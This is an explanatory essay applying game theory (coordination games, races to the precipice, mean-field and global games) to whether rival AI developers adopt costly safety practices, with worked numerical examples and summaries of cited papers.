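# Coordination among many AI developers on a shared safety practice

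## When adopting a safety practice pays only if others adopt it

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, can voluntarily adopt safety practices, which are precautions that take time and money. For example, a developer may have outside experts evaluate each new model before release, or commit to pausing when its models reach a stated level of risk. The cost of a practice depends partly on what competitors do. A company that waits three months for an evaluation will lose customers to rivals that release at once, but few or none if its rivals also wait. Developers may therefore be willing to adopt a practice if enough others do, but unwilling to go first.

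*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Leaders of several rival firms voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh note that each firm may still reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with an example from professional ice hockey. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". Players feared that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage in play and that opponents would ridicule them. The ridicule stops once most players wear helmets, but the disadvantage may persist, because a player who takes his helmet off when everyone else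 keeps theirs on might still see and skate a little better. Much of the argument over AI safety practices is about whether the disadvantage of adopting them would also persist after most developers had done so, or would disappear as the ridicule does.

### The tipping share

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players here are many developers, all alike, and each either adopts a given safety practice or does not. The adoption share, x, is the fraction of the other developers that have adopted it. An adopter gains s a year privately, from customers who prefer tested systems, insurers who charge less and a smaller exposure to lawsuits. It also loses k(1 - x) a year in business to the rivals that have not adopted. What a developer gets from adopting, minus what it gets from not adopting, is the private gain from adopting:

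s - k(1 - x)

Take k = 10 and consider two values of s.

| Share of the others that have adopted (x) | Private gain when s = 6 | Private gain when s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -4 | -6 |
| 0.2 | -2 | -4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | -2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is already playing a best reply, so that nobody gains by changing alone. If no one else has adopted, the private gain is s - k. That is negative whenever s is smaller than k, so staying out is the best reply and "nobody adopts" is an equilibrium. If everyone else has adopted, the private gain is s, which is positive, and "everybody adopts" is an equilibrium too. Between these extremes the gain climbs steadily with x and crosses zero once, where s = k(1 - x). Solving for x gives the tipping share:

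x* = 1 - s/k

The tipping share is 0.4 when s = 6 and 0.6 when s = 4. A population split at the tipping share is also in equilibrium, since every developer is indifferent, but this equilibrium is unstable. One more adoption makes adopting the better choice for the rest, and one withdrawal makes it the worse choice. There are two stable outcomes only when s is between 0 and k. A developer with s above k would adopt alone, and one with a negative s would not adopt even if all the others did.

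When each developer wants to adopt a safety practice only if enough others do, the developers are in a coordination game, which has several stable outcomes. Their choices are strategic complements, meaning that adopting becomes more attractive to each developer as more of the others adopt. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) expresses this property as increasing differences: the payoff from switching to an action rises each time another player switches to it. In one of its examples, each of ten players can stay out and receive 4, or join and receive the number of other players who have joined. Everyone staying out and everyone joining are both equilibria, and if five players join, the other five do best by joining too. But the first player to join receives nothing while the others stay out. Heal and Kunreuther point out that joining first is rational only if the game has further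 rounds in which the player can recover the early loss.

In both versions of the running example, every developer is better off if all adopt, by 6 a year when s = 6 and by 4 when s = 4, but they may still not all adopt. A developer does better by adopting only if it expects enough of its rivals to adopt, two-fifths when s = 6 and three-fifths when s = 4. Risk dominance, a test used to predict behaviour when players are unsure of each other, sets the dividing line at one half, so it favours adoption when s = 6 and non-adoption when s = 4.

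### Why shared safety is not enough

So far the payoffs leave out the main purpose of a safety practice, which is to make a disaster less likely. Suppose that universal adoption would lower the risk by an amount worth 20 a year to every developer, adopter or not, and that each adoption contributes equally. With N developers, one adoption is then worth 20/N to each of them. A developer deciding what to do already enjoys the reduction that others have produced, and keeps it whichever way it decides. When it subtracts the payoff of staying out from the payoff of adopting, that whole amount cancels, and what remains is

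s - k(1 - x) + 20/N

With a thousand developers, the last term is 0.02. For an atomistic developer, one so small that its own choice does not noticeably change the total, the term falls to zero, so the shared benefit, however large, does not affect its decision.

A problem with only shared benefits and private costs is a free-riding problem. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe AI safety this way in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, because a single company cannot capture all the benefits of safety measures but bears their costs directly. If the practice had no private benefit and cost a flat 8 a year regardless of what rivals did, small developers would each be better off by 12 if all of them adopted than if none did. But unlike in a coordination problem, any one of them would gain 8 by dropping out, however many others had adopted. Schelling measures such situations by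 the smallest coalition whose members do better than if nobody had joined. Here that is two-fifths of the developers, the share at which the shared benefit (20 times 0.4) equals the cost of 8. This matches the tipping share for s = 6, but outsiders want to join once adoption passes the tipping share, whereas members of a coalition past Schelling's threshold are glad it exists but would still prefer to be outside it.

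Coordination needs something that affects adopters in particular, either a private benefit or a cost that falls as rivals adopt. The running example has both. Without the private benefit s, the private gain from adopting is -k(1 - x), which rises to zero only when every rival has adopted, and even then a developer is indifferent. With s but a cost that doesn't vary with adoption, the gain is constant, so developers either all adopt without needing assurance about others or all refuse. Costs can fall for reasons other than competition. Heal and Kunreuther cite unleaded petrol, for which American carmakers and refiners paid the fixed costs of redesigning engines and refineries, and other countries then adopted the fuel more cheaply. The first developers to work out a usable evaluation method might similarly lower the cost for later ones.

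The cancellation is exact only for very small players, but frontier AI has a small number of large developers. With ten developers, the leftover term 20/N is 2, which has the same effect as adding 2 to s. When s = 6, this lowers the tipping share from 0.4 to 0.2. With two firms, concern about a shared disaster can be enough to sustain restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose how fast to advance, and no customer or insurer rewards caution. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, which improves steadily, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their profits. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing (advancing at the speed of safety progress) is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is.

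The incentive to adopt a safety practice also depends on how individual risks combine. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) claims that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry. If a single holdout is enough to cause the disaster, a developer's own restraint prevents it only when all the others are restrained too. If nine rivals each keep to the practice independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all nine do so is about 39 percent. With ninety-nine such rivals, the chance is close to zero, which leaves the developer little incentive to adopt the practice.

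### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

Most writing on AI races uses two-player games. Each player can adopt or skip the practice, so there are four possible outcomes, and how the players rank them determines which game they are playing.

| Game | Ranking from best to worst | Best reply | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | skip alone, both adopt, neither adopts, adopt alone | skip, whatever the rival does | neither adopts |
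| Stag hunt | both adopt, skip alone, neither adopts, adopt alone (the middle two may tie) | do as the rival does | both adopt, or neither does |
| Chicken | skip alone, both adopt, adopt alone, neither adopts | do the opposite of the rival | one adopts and the other skips |

The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Two developers in the running example face a stag hunt when s = 6 and shared risk is ignored. Each receives 6 if both adopt, -4 if it adopts alone, and 0 if it skips, whatever the other does.

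The running example is a stag hunt because it assumes that a developer can't take business from slower, more careful rivals by skipping the practice itself. A sceptic would question that assumption. The term k(1 - x) counts only the business an adopter loses to rivals that skip the practice. If skipping it would also win a developer business worth m when all the others have adopted, and proportionally less when fewer have, the private gain from adopting becomes s - k(1 - x) - mx. This equals s - k when nobody else adopts and s - m when everybody else does. The running example sets m at zero. If m were 8, with s = 6 and k = 10, the gain would run from -4 to -2 and adopting would never pay. Since everyone would still prefer universal adoption to none, this is the many-player form of the prisoner's dilemma. The game becomes chicken when s is above k and below m. With s = 6, k = 4 and m = 8,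 for example, adopting pays only when fewer than half of the others do it.

AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if a short lead is worth more to a developer than everything it gains by being careful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning of those who want their country to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In this reconstruction, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. These values assume that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it allows one actor to dominate the others, that a nation's security depends on who that actor is, and that someone else is racing or will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the ranking, arguing that a race raises catastrophic risks for the winner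 too and that the winner may not achieve domination. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, and a player in a stag hunt would conclude the same.

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how the risk of losing control determines whether two sides face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Let W be the value of building a superhuman system first and controlling it, D the harm if the builder loses control, and q the probability of losing control. If neither side builds, both receive 0. A side that builds alone can expect (1 - q)W - qD, which is positive when q is below W/(W + D). Below that threshold, each side would break a mutual pause, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each side would keep the pause if the other did, and the game is a stag hunt. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10 percent. The shared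 risk does not cancel out here, because a side that builds while the other pauses creates all of the risk itself.

Chicken requires that adopting the practice alone be better for a developer than nobody adopting it. That could happen if one careful developer's work protected everyone, say by finding a flaw common to all current models, or if a race among all of them were so dangerous that each would rather yield than take part. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar but asymmetric case. They model two states, one ahead of the other, that either pause or race at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both race when they are nearly level and rate the harm from losing control as low, and both pause when they rate it as very high. Between these extremes, there is one region where a mutual pause is stable if each trusts the other, and another where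 the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause possible under more conditions. The paper is a preprint about states, and readers must supply their own estimate of the harm from losing control, so it doesn't show which of these outcomes to expect in the actual race.

Adopting a safety practice alone is the worst outcome for a laboratory in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The games differ in whether the laboratory would keep to the practice after its competitors had adopted it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists what a laboratory would bear if it alone accepted stricter standards of evidence for its safety claims, such as disclosure, hostile replication of its results and delay, and calls the situation a classic coordination failure. This list doesn't show which game the laboratories are in, because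 it covers only the burdens of going first.

The choice that earns more in a single round can earn less over a whole race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which unsafe play earns more in each round, and two players who are always unsafe earn more per round than two who are always safe. Over the whole race, the two safe players collect 59 each. The two unsafe players each collect 68 multiplied by the probability of avoiding a private disaster, which is less than 59 once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent.

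### A race that the least careful can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the pessimistic case as a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 - e if another team succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

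Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level z. A team that cuts its level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth ze. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of ε. The two effects balance when ze/μ = 1/n, so that

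z = μ/(en)

or full safety where the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity makes two teams perfectly safe and brings five teams down to 60 percent. Information makes matters worse in this example: if the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival behind it has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

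These results depend on assuming that there is a single prize, that less safety always improves a team's chance of winning it, and that teams choose their level of safety only once. In the model, no customer, insurer or court rewards care, so a team is cautious only because it does not want its own victory to end in disaster. Teams still choose full safety when μ is at least en, that is, when skill counts for much more than risk-taking. But Armstrong and colleagues derive one symmetric equilibrium for each setting, and developers in a bad one have no better equilibrium to move to together. Safety would improve with fewer teams (in most settings), less enmity, or an agreement that holds teams to choices they would not make by themselves.

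### The case that cooperation is within reach

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts with three incentives that lead firms in other industries to make safe products: market demand, liability and regulation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI, itself a developer. They concede that these incentives are weaker in AI, because buyers cannot judge how safe a system is and much of the harm would fall on third parties, and that competition weakens them further. However, drug companies also hurry to reach the market, and they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market penalize drug companies for their failures. If they are right, institutions can change the size of s.

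They then consider two firms. Let a be a firm's payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect, and let p be the probability it assigns to the other's cooperation. Cooperating is rational when

pa + (1 - p)b > pc + (1 - p)d

In the running example with s = 6, a is 6, b is -4, and c and d are 0, so the condition becomes p > 0.4. With s = 4 it becomes p > 0.6. The confidence a firm needs in one rival equals the tipping share in a crowd. Besides more trust, the formula implies four ways to make cooperation easier: raise the value of mutual cooperation, reduce the loss from cooperating alone, reduce the gain from defecting alone, and make mutual defection less attractive. OpenAI's summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), uses lead-free solder to illustrate the loss from cooperating alone. European rules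 required it in any electronics sold in the EU, so a manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that did not. In the running example such a rule reduces k, and with s = 4, cutting k from 10 to 8 lowers the tipping share from 0.6 to 0.5.

Askell and colleagues assume that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that this may not be true in AI. They treat firms as seeking only profit, which they consider a worst case rather than an accurate description. They also think that modeling the situation as a game played once makes the outlook seem too bleak, since firms that meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish failures to cooperate, though very rapid progress in AI would remove much of that opportunity. More trust does not help in every game. They note that in chicken, a firm that becomes surer of its rival's caution has less reason to be cautious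 itself.

They report that the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator with real sanctions backs it. This is evidence for self-regulation backed by government sanctions, but only weak evidence that mutual confidence would be enough. Their disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues is mostly about how much careful developers gain from being careful and how much of that gain a lone holdout can take from them.

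Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited by its assumptions that firms see each other's actions perfectly and can only cooperate or defect. A fuller analysis has to include four features of AI development. First, there are many developers, so each responds to the share that have adopted the practice as well as to particular rivals. Second, developers plan ahead, so one that expects the share to pass the tipping point next year may accept a loss now. Third, they can't observe each other reliably, because a company can announce an evaluation and then carry out a perfunctory one. Fourth, some of their choices are irreversible. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot take them back.

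## Treating many developers as a single adoption share

A developer with nine rivals faces 512 possible combinations of adopters and non-adopters. With thirty rivals there are more than a billion, and a complete strategy needs a choice for each one. In *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, Adlakha and Johari (2010) argue that analysing large games this way is practically impossible to compute, and that it is hard to believe any player keeps track of every other. They instead use a mean-field approximation, borrowed from the physics of large systems. Each developer responds only to the share of developers that have adopted the practice, and treats its own effect on that share as zero.

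The approximation works as a loop:

1. Guess a path for the adoption share from today to some final date.
2. Find the best plan for one developer that takes this path as given.
3. Suppose that every developer follows this plan, and compute the path of the share that results.
4. If the result differs from the guess, make it the new guess and start again.

A mean-field equilibrium is a path of the adoption share that comes true when developers expect it and act accordingly. In the running example with s = 6, if developers guess that the share will stay at 0.2, adopters would lose 2 a year, so they would drop the practice and the share would fall, which contradicts the guess. The guess that everyone adopts forever is self-consistent, and so is the guess that no one ever does. Adlakha and Johari use a simpler version in which players guess a long-run average of the population rather than a whole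 path.

### The two equations

A mean-field game consists of one equation for the individual and one for the population. Suppose that a developer can work towards switching between adopting and not adopting. If it works with intensity a, it has a chance a per year of completing the switch and pays a²/2 a year for the effort. (Other models fix the average number of times a year that a developer can reconsider, the revision rate.) Let D be the value of being an adopter minus the value of not being one, counting everything that follows from each position. The value equation is

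rD = s - k(1 - x) - D|D|/2 + dD/dt

Here r is the discount rate, which measures how much less developers value later gains than earlier ones, x is the adoption share at that moment, and dD/dt is the speed at which D is changing. The left side is the yearly return needed to justify valuing the adopter's position at D more than the non-adopter's. The right side is the actual return, which consists of this year's private gain, a correction and any change in D.

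The correction arises because developers can switch. A non-adopter working to switch at intensity a gains aD a year and gives up a²/2, so its best choice is a = D, for a net gain of D²/2. Only non-adopters have this option, so it reduces the advantage of having already adopted. When D is negative, adopters have the option to leave, and the correction changes sign. Writing the term with |D|, the absolute value of D, covers both cases.

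The flow equation describes how the share moves when everyone behaves this way:

dx/dt = (1 - x)D if D is positive, and xD if D is negative

If adopting is worth more than not adopting, each non-adopter joins at rate D, and non-adopters make up a fraction 1 - x of the population. If it is worth less, each adopter leaves at rate |D|. The flow equation is solved forward from today's share. The value equation is solved backward from the final date, because the value of a position today depends on what happens later. Each equation needs the other's solution, so the loop is necessary.

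With s = 6 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, three constant shares satisfy both equations. D is about 3.4 when everyone has adopted, about -2.7 when no one has, and zero at the tipping share of 0.4. These three shares are the equilibria of the game without time, and the equations also describe the paths from one share to another.

### The error from a small number of developers

The approximation replaces the actual adoption share with its expected value. If each of N developers adopts independently with probability p, the actual share has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from p, of

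√(p(1 - p)/N)

When p is one half, the standard deviation of the adoption share is about 0.20 for 6 developers and 0.02 for 600. When s = 6, the expected private gain from adopting is 1 a year. With 6 rivals, the standard deviation of that gain is 2, and there is a 34 percent chance that too few adopt for the developer to avoid a loss. With 600 rivals, the standard deviation is only 0.2, so the developer can count on a gain of roughly 1, and the chance of a loss is below one in a million.

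Having many developers makes the adoption share more predictable only if their decisions are independent. Developers read the same news, hire from the same pool and answer to the same governments. If any two developers' choices have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the adoption share with 600 developers is 0.16 instead of 0.02, and adding more developers hardly lowers it. A mean-field model can include common shocks, but the adoption share then follows a random path, and developers have to plan for many possible paths.

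### Which equilibria also exist in the finite game

Mathematicians have studied the link between the finite game and its mean-field version in both directions, and starting from the mean-field equilibrium is easier. If all the other players in a large finite game follow the mean-field plan, one player can gain very little by doing something else, so the plan is an approximate equilibrium. To show this, Adlakha and Johari assume that payoffs are bounded and that payoffs and the movement between states vary continuously with the population. *Mean-field games of optimal stopping* (2023) proves it for games in which each player chooses when to take a single step, such as leaving a market.

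The harder question is whether exact equilibria of the finite game approach a mean-field equilibrium as players are added. In *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (2018), Nutz, San Martin and Tan show that they do in a stopping game of this kind if the mean-field equilibrium is unique. Many general theorems guarantee uniqueness by assuming that players prefer to be in a different state from most other players. Developers in a coordination game prefer to match the others, so these theorems don't apply. The easier result about approximate equilibria doesn't settle the question, because an approximate equilibrium may have no exact equilibrium near it.

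*On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that uses the two equations above with no discounting and no payoffs until a final date T. At that date, an adopter gets 4x - 2 more than a non-adopter, which is the private gain with s = 2 and k = 4, so the tipping share is one half. Suppose that 60 percent have adopted at the start. If T is below about 1.02, there is one mean-field equilibrium. If T is 2, solving their equation gives three equilibria, which end with 95, 47 and 8 percent adopted. In the last, developers abandon the practice because they expect everyone else to, even though a majority had adopted it at the start.

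The finite version of this game has only one symmetric equilibrium, and in it a player on the majority's side never makes an effort to switch. A share that starts above one half therefore cannot fall, and as the number of players, N, grows, the equilibrium approaches the path to 95 percent. The other two paths are still approximate equilibria, but no exact symmetric equilibrium approaches them. The error in a player's expected payoff shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the expected gap between the player's behaviour in the two games is at most a constant divided by √N. Both constants grow without limit as the starting share approaches one half, so the approximation is least reliable near the tipping share, where it matters most which way developers go. Cecchin and colleagues have no proof for a start at exactly one half, but in their simulations the population moves up or down with equal probability.

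Other games have more than one equilibrium even with a finite number of players. Nutz and colleagues model a bank run in which depositors decide when to withdraw for good. Each depositor sees a private warning signal that grows over time, and withdraws when the signal plus a multiple of the share of others who have left reaches the interest rate. At some moments a group of depositors could all leave together or all stay, and either would be an equilibrium, so the finite game has many equilibria too.

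They find that the answer depends on how strongly the population responds to a small change in the share. If the developers' private benefits in the running example are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, there are three equilibria, in which almost no developers, about 37 percent or almost all adopt. At the middle one, an extra percentage point of adopters would make adopting worthwhile for almost four percentage points more. Near the other two, it would attract practically no one. In the bank-run model, equilibria with a response of less than one for one are limits of equilibria with finitely many players. Those with a much stronger response are not, and appear only as one possible result of a random mixture of equilibria. If this carries over to safety practices, an industry resting at its tipping share is an artifact of the approximation, while very low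 and very high adoption are both real possibilities.

### A lowest and a highest equilibrium

Adlakha and Johari prove that a mean-field equilibrium exists in a broad class of games with strategic complements, and their argument also explains why there is often more than one. When players expect a higher population state, such as more investment in security, they choose higher actions, which produce a higher state. Under this condition, a theorem by Alfred Tarski guarantees that at least one expected state matches the state it produces, which makes it an equilibrium. Among the equilibria in which players whose own state is higher also take higher actions, there is a lowest and a highest.

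They also describe how players could reach these equilibria without much foresight. In each period, every player observes the current population and chooses the best plan, assuming that the population will not change. If everyone begins in the lowest state, the population rises step by step to the lowest equilibrium, and if everyone begins in the highest state, it falls to the highest one. An industry in which no developer has adopted a practice may therefore settle at low adoption even though high adoption would also be stable.

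A reward for higher actions can raise the lowest and highest equilibria and cannot lower either, but a small reward may have little effect. In the example with varied benefits, raising the average benefit from 6 to 7 leaves the lowest equilibrium close to zero. At an average of about 7.9, the low equilibrium disappears, and adoption that starts at zero rises until it is almost full. The mean-field approximation gives such thresholds, but below them it doesn't determine which equilibrium the developers will reach.

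### An estimated case: digital payments in Costa Rica

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, fitted a mean-field model to data on SINPE Móvil, a payment app that the Central Bank of Costa Rica launched in May 2015. By 2021 more than 60 percent of adults used it, and payments worth about a tenth of the country's GDP passed through it. In the model, a person pays a fixed cost to adopt the app and then receives a benefit at the rate

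b(θ₀ + θₙN)

where N is the share of people who have adopted, b is the person's own use for the app, θ₀ is the part of the benefit that does not depend on others, and θₙ is the strength of the complementarity. Each person adopts once b passes a threshold, which is lower when they expect more people to join.

Adoption is gradual because b changes randomly over time, so some people wait to see whether the app will become more useful to them. If b is fixed, a population that starts without the app jumps immediately to its final level of adoption. The model has a highest and a lowest adoption path, which do not cross. When the initial share of adopters is below a critical mass, there is an equilibrium in which no one else ever adopts. If the complementarity is strong enough, there are also two steady states with some adoption, and Alvarez and colleagues find that only the higher one is stable.

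θₙ is hard to estimate because colleagues resemble each other and may take up an app for the same reasons without influencing one another. Alvarez and colleagues used mass layoffs, which changed people's coworkers for reasons largely unrelated to the app. They followed displaced workers who already had the app, because those workers already knew it existed. Their evidence supports the claim that people used the app more because a larger share of their coworkers had it. In the calibrated model, the best subsidy brings everyone to adopt. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* reports the same result and describes the estimated complementarities as sizable. But the model in the 2023 version reproduces the slow start only with an added process in which people hear of the app at random, so waiting for others does not explain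 all of the delay.

*Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption*, by Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues, reports that Brazil's Pix and Costa Rica's SINPE Móvil reached nearly all income groups within five years, while a similar app, Mexico's CoDi, remained little used. This contrast is consistent with both low and high adoption being stable. But the paper attributes the success of Pix and SINPE Móvil to low adoption costs, strong network effects, coordination among providers and early publicity, so the three countries may have had different conditions for adoption rather than reaching different stable outcomes under the same conditions.

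The Costa Rican study is good evidence that a mean-field model with complementarities can describe a real population, but that population has millions of members who do not compete with one another. Even there, the share of adopters in a user's own network mattered more than the national share. Three quarters of transactions were between coworkers, neighbours or relatives, so the estimates use the network share. For a leading AI laboratory, the equivalent would be the share among the few laboratories that could take its customers. Adoption by a thousand small developers might make little difference to it.

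### A few large laboratories

Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, regards mean-field games as suited to many small, interchangeable agents, each affected by the others in aggregate rather than individually. Leading AI laboratories don't fit this description. If there are six, each makes up a fifth of the share that any other faces. When one adopts a practice, the private gain for each of the others rises by 2 a year, and when one withdraws, it falls by the same amount.

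Each laboratory can also affect the risk. With six of them, the value to an adopter of its own effect on the shared risk, 20/N in the earlier example, is about 3.3 a year. Including this amount changes the number of rivals that must adopt before adopting pays:

| | Shared risk ignored, as in the mean-field version | Own effect on risk included |
|---|---|---|
| s = 6 | more than 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
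| s = 4 | more than 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In this example, the approximation makes coordination look harder than it is. Under the approximation, no single developer affects the average that the others respond to, so it also leaves out the rewards and punishments that Askell and colleagues expect among firms that interact repeatedly.

Adlakha and Johari acknowledge that an industry may have too few firms for the approximation to be accurate. They argue in its defense that firms may in practice respond to a rough average, and mention that economists have used such models successfully for industries with relatively few firms. Smaller AI companies may respond to a rough average, since they have little reason to follow every competitor. The largest laboratories are less likely to, because each can watch the few others directly and has a strong reason to do so.

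Major-minor models keep the approximation for the small players and treat the large ones individually. *Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players* (2016) models one major player and a mass of minor players, and the major player's influence on them does not vanish as their number grows. The major player's payoffs and movements depend on how the minor players are distributed, and each minor player's depend on what the major player does. The adoption share therefore has a different path for each course the major player might take. In equilibrium, the major player must also be doing the best it can. The paper proves that such equilibria are approximate equilibria of games with one major player and a large but finite number of minor ones.

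Suppose that half of the business an adopter can lose would go to one large laboratory and the other half to many small developers. Let x now be the share of small developers that have adopted. A small developer's private gain is then s - 5(1 - x) if the large laboratory has adopted and s - 5 - 5(1 - x) if it has not. When s = 6, every small developer gains by adopting if the large laboratory has adopted, whatever the other small developers do. If the laboratory has not adopted, the tipping share is 0.8. When s = 4, no small developer will adopt unless the large laboratory does. If it does, the tipping share is 0.2, so the small developers still have a coordination problem, but a much easier one. The large laboratory can take these reactions into account when it decides, which is why a single visible commitment can matter so much among few players.

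When there are several large laboratories, they still have to coordinate with each other. If each of six laboratories can either adopt the practice or not, there are 64 combinations, and the small developers' behaviour has to be worked out for each. That is manageable, but the laboratories' own choices form an ordinary finite game, in which each may still wait for the others.

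## Which outcome is selected when developers are unsure of each other

In the running example, "everybody adopts" and "nobody adopts" are both stable, whether s is 6 or 4. Which one developers reach depends on what each expects the others to do, and the payoffs alone don't determine that. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed two criteria for predicting which outcome is selected. The payoff-dominant outcome is the stable outcome that gives every player the most, which here is universal adoption for any s above zero. The risk-dominant outcome is the one that looks safer to players who do not know what the others will do.

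### Risk dominance with two developers and with many

Suppose there are only two developers. If both adopt, each receives s and would lose s by dropping the practice alone. If neither adopts, each receives 0 and would lose k - s by adopting alone. Under the general test in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the risk-dominant outcome is the stable outcome with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating. Adoption is therefore risk-dominant if s² > (k - s)², or s > k/2. With k = 10 and s = 6, the products are 36 for adoption and 16 for non-adoption. With s = 4, they are 16 for adoption and 36 for non-adoption.

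When the two players are alike, a simpler calculation gives the same answer. Each player assumes the other is equally likely to adopt or not, so adopting is worth s - k/2 on average.

With many developers, the belief has to cover every possible adoption share. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use the belief that all shares from 0 to 1 are equally likely. They call it Laplacian, after Laplace's suggestion that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally probable. The average of 1 - x is then one half, and the expected private gain from adopting is

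s - k/2

This is 1 when s = 6 and -1 when s = 4. Adoption is therefore risk-dominant when s exceeds 5, or equivalently when the tipping share is below one half.

Koh, Li and Uzui (2025), in *Inertial Coordination Games*, define the risk-dominant action in a population as the best reply when exactly half of the population acts. They study players who keep learning, and find that risk dominance predicts long-run behaviour only if learning is slow. Their definition agrees with the one based on a uniform belief in the running example because the loss to rivals falls linearly as adoption rises. The two can disagree when the loss isn't linear. If an adopter lost the full 10 a year until 70 percent of its rivals had adopted and nothing after that, the expected loss would be 7 under the uniform belief but 10 under the belief that exactly half adopt. A developer with s = 8 would adopt only under the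 uniform belief.

When s = 4, risk dominance favours an outcome that is worse for every developer than universal adoption, which would earn each of them 4 a year. The cutoff is lower for large developers because they also count their own effect on the shared risk, which is worth 20/N to each of N developers in the earlier example. This lowers the cutoff from 5 to 5 - 20/N. With ten developers the cutoff is 3, so risk dominance would favour universal adoption at s = 4.

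### How small private errors leave a single cutoff

Risk dominance is so far only a rule of thumb, and developers might have no reason to follow it. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) derived it from weaker assumptions in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, for games with two players and two choices. They assumed that each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, which makes the situation a global game. Morris and Shin present the argument for many players, and their main example is the running example with all payoffs divided by k.

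Suppose no developer knows s exactly. Each has its own reading, equal to the true s plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Before seeing its reading, a developer considers every value of s equally likely. A developer with a reading below 0 expects to lose from the practice even if everyone else adopts it, so it stays out. A developer with a reading above 10 expects to gain even if no one else adopts it, so it adopts.

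A developer whose reading is 1 also stays out. It knows that rivals with readings below 0 will stay out, and because both its own reading and a rival's contain an error, it puts the chance that any given rival's reading is below 0 at about 24 percent. Even if all the other rivals adopted, it would expect to lose 2.4 a year to those that stayed out, more than the 1 it expects to gain privately. The same calculation rules out adoption for every reading up to about 1.5 and, once developers know that, for somewhat higher readings too. A matching argument works down from 10.

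| Round | Developers with readings below this stay out | Developers with readings above this adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Limit | 5 | 5 |

A developer with a reading of 4 is almost certain that universal adoption would be worthwhile. But by the seventh round, no belief consistent with its rivals' reasoning would justify adopting the practice.

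The limit stays at 5 when the readings are more accurate, but reaching it takes more rounds. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the second round only reaches 0.27. The accuracy of the readings determines how closely developers' choices agree. When the true s is 6, about 84 percent of developers adopt if the standard deviation is 1, and almost all do if it is 0.1. When s is 4, about 16 percent adopt if the standard deviation is 1, and almost none do if it is 0.1.

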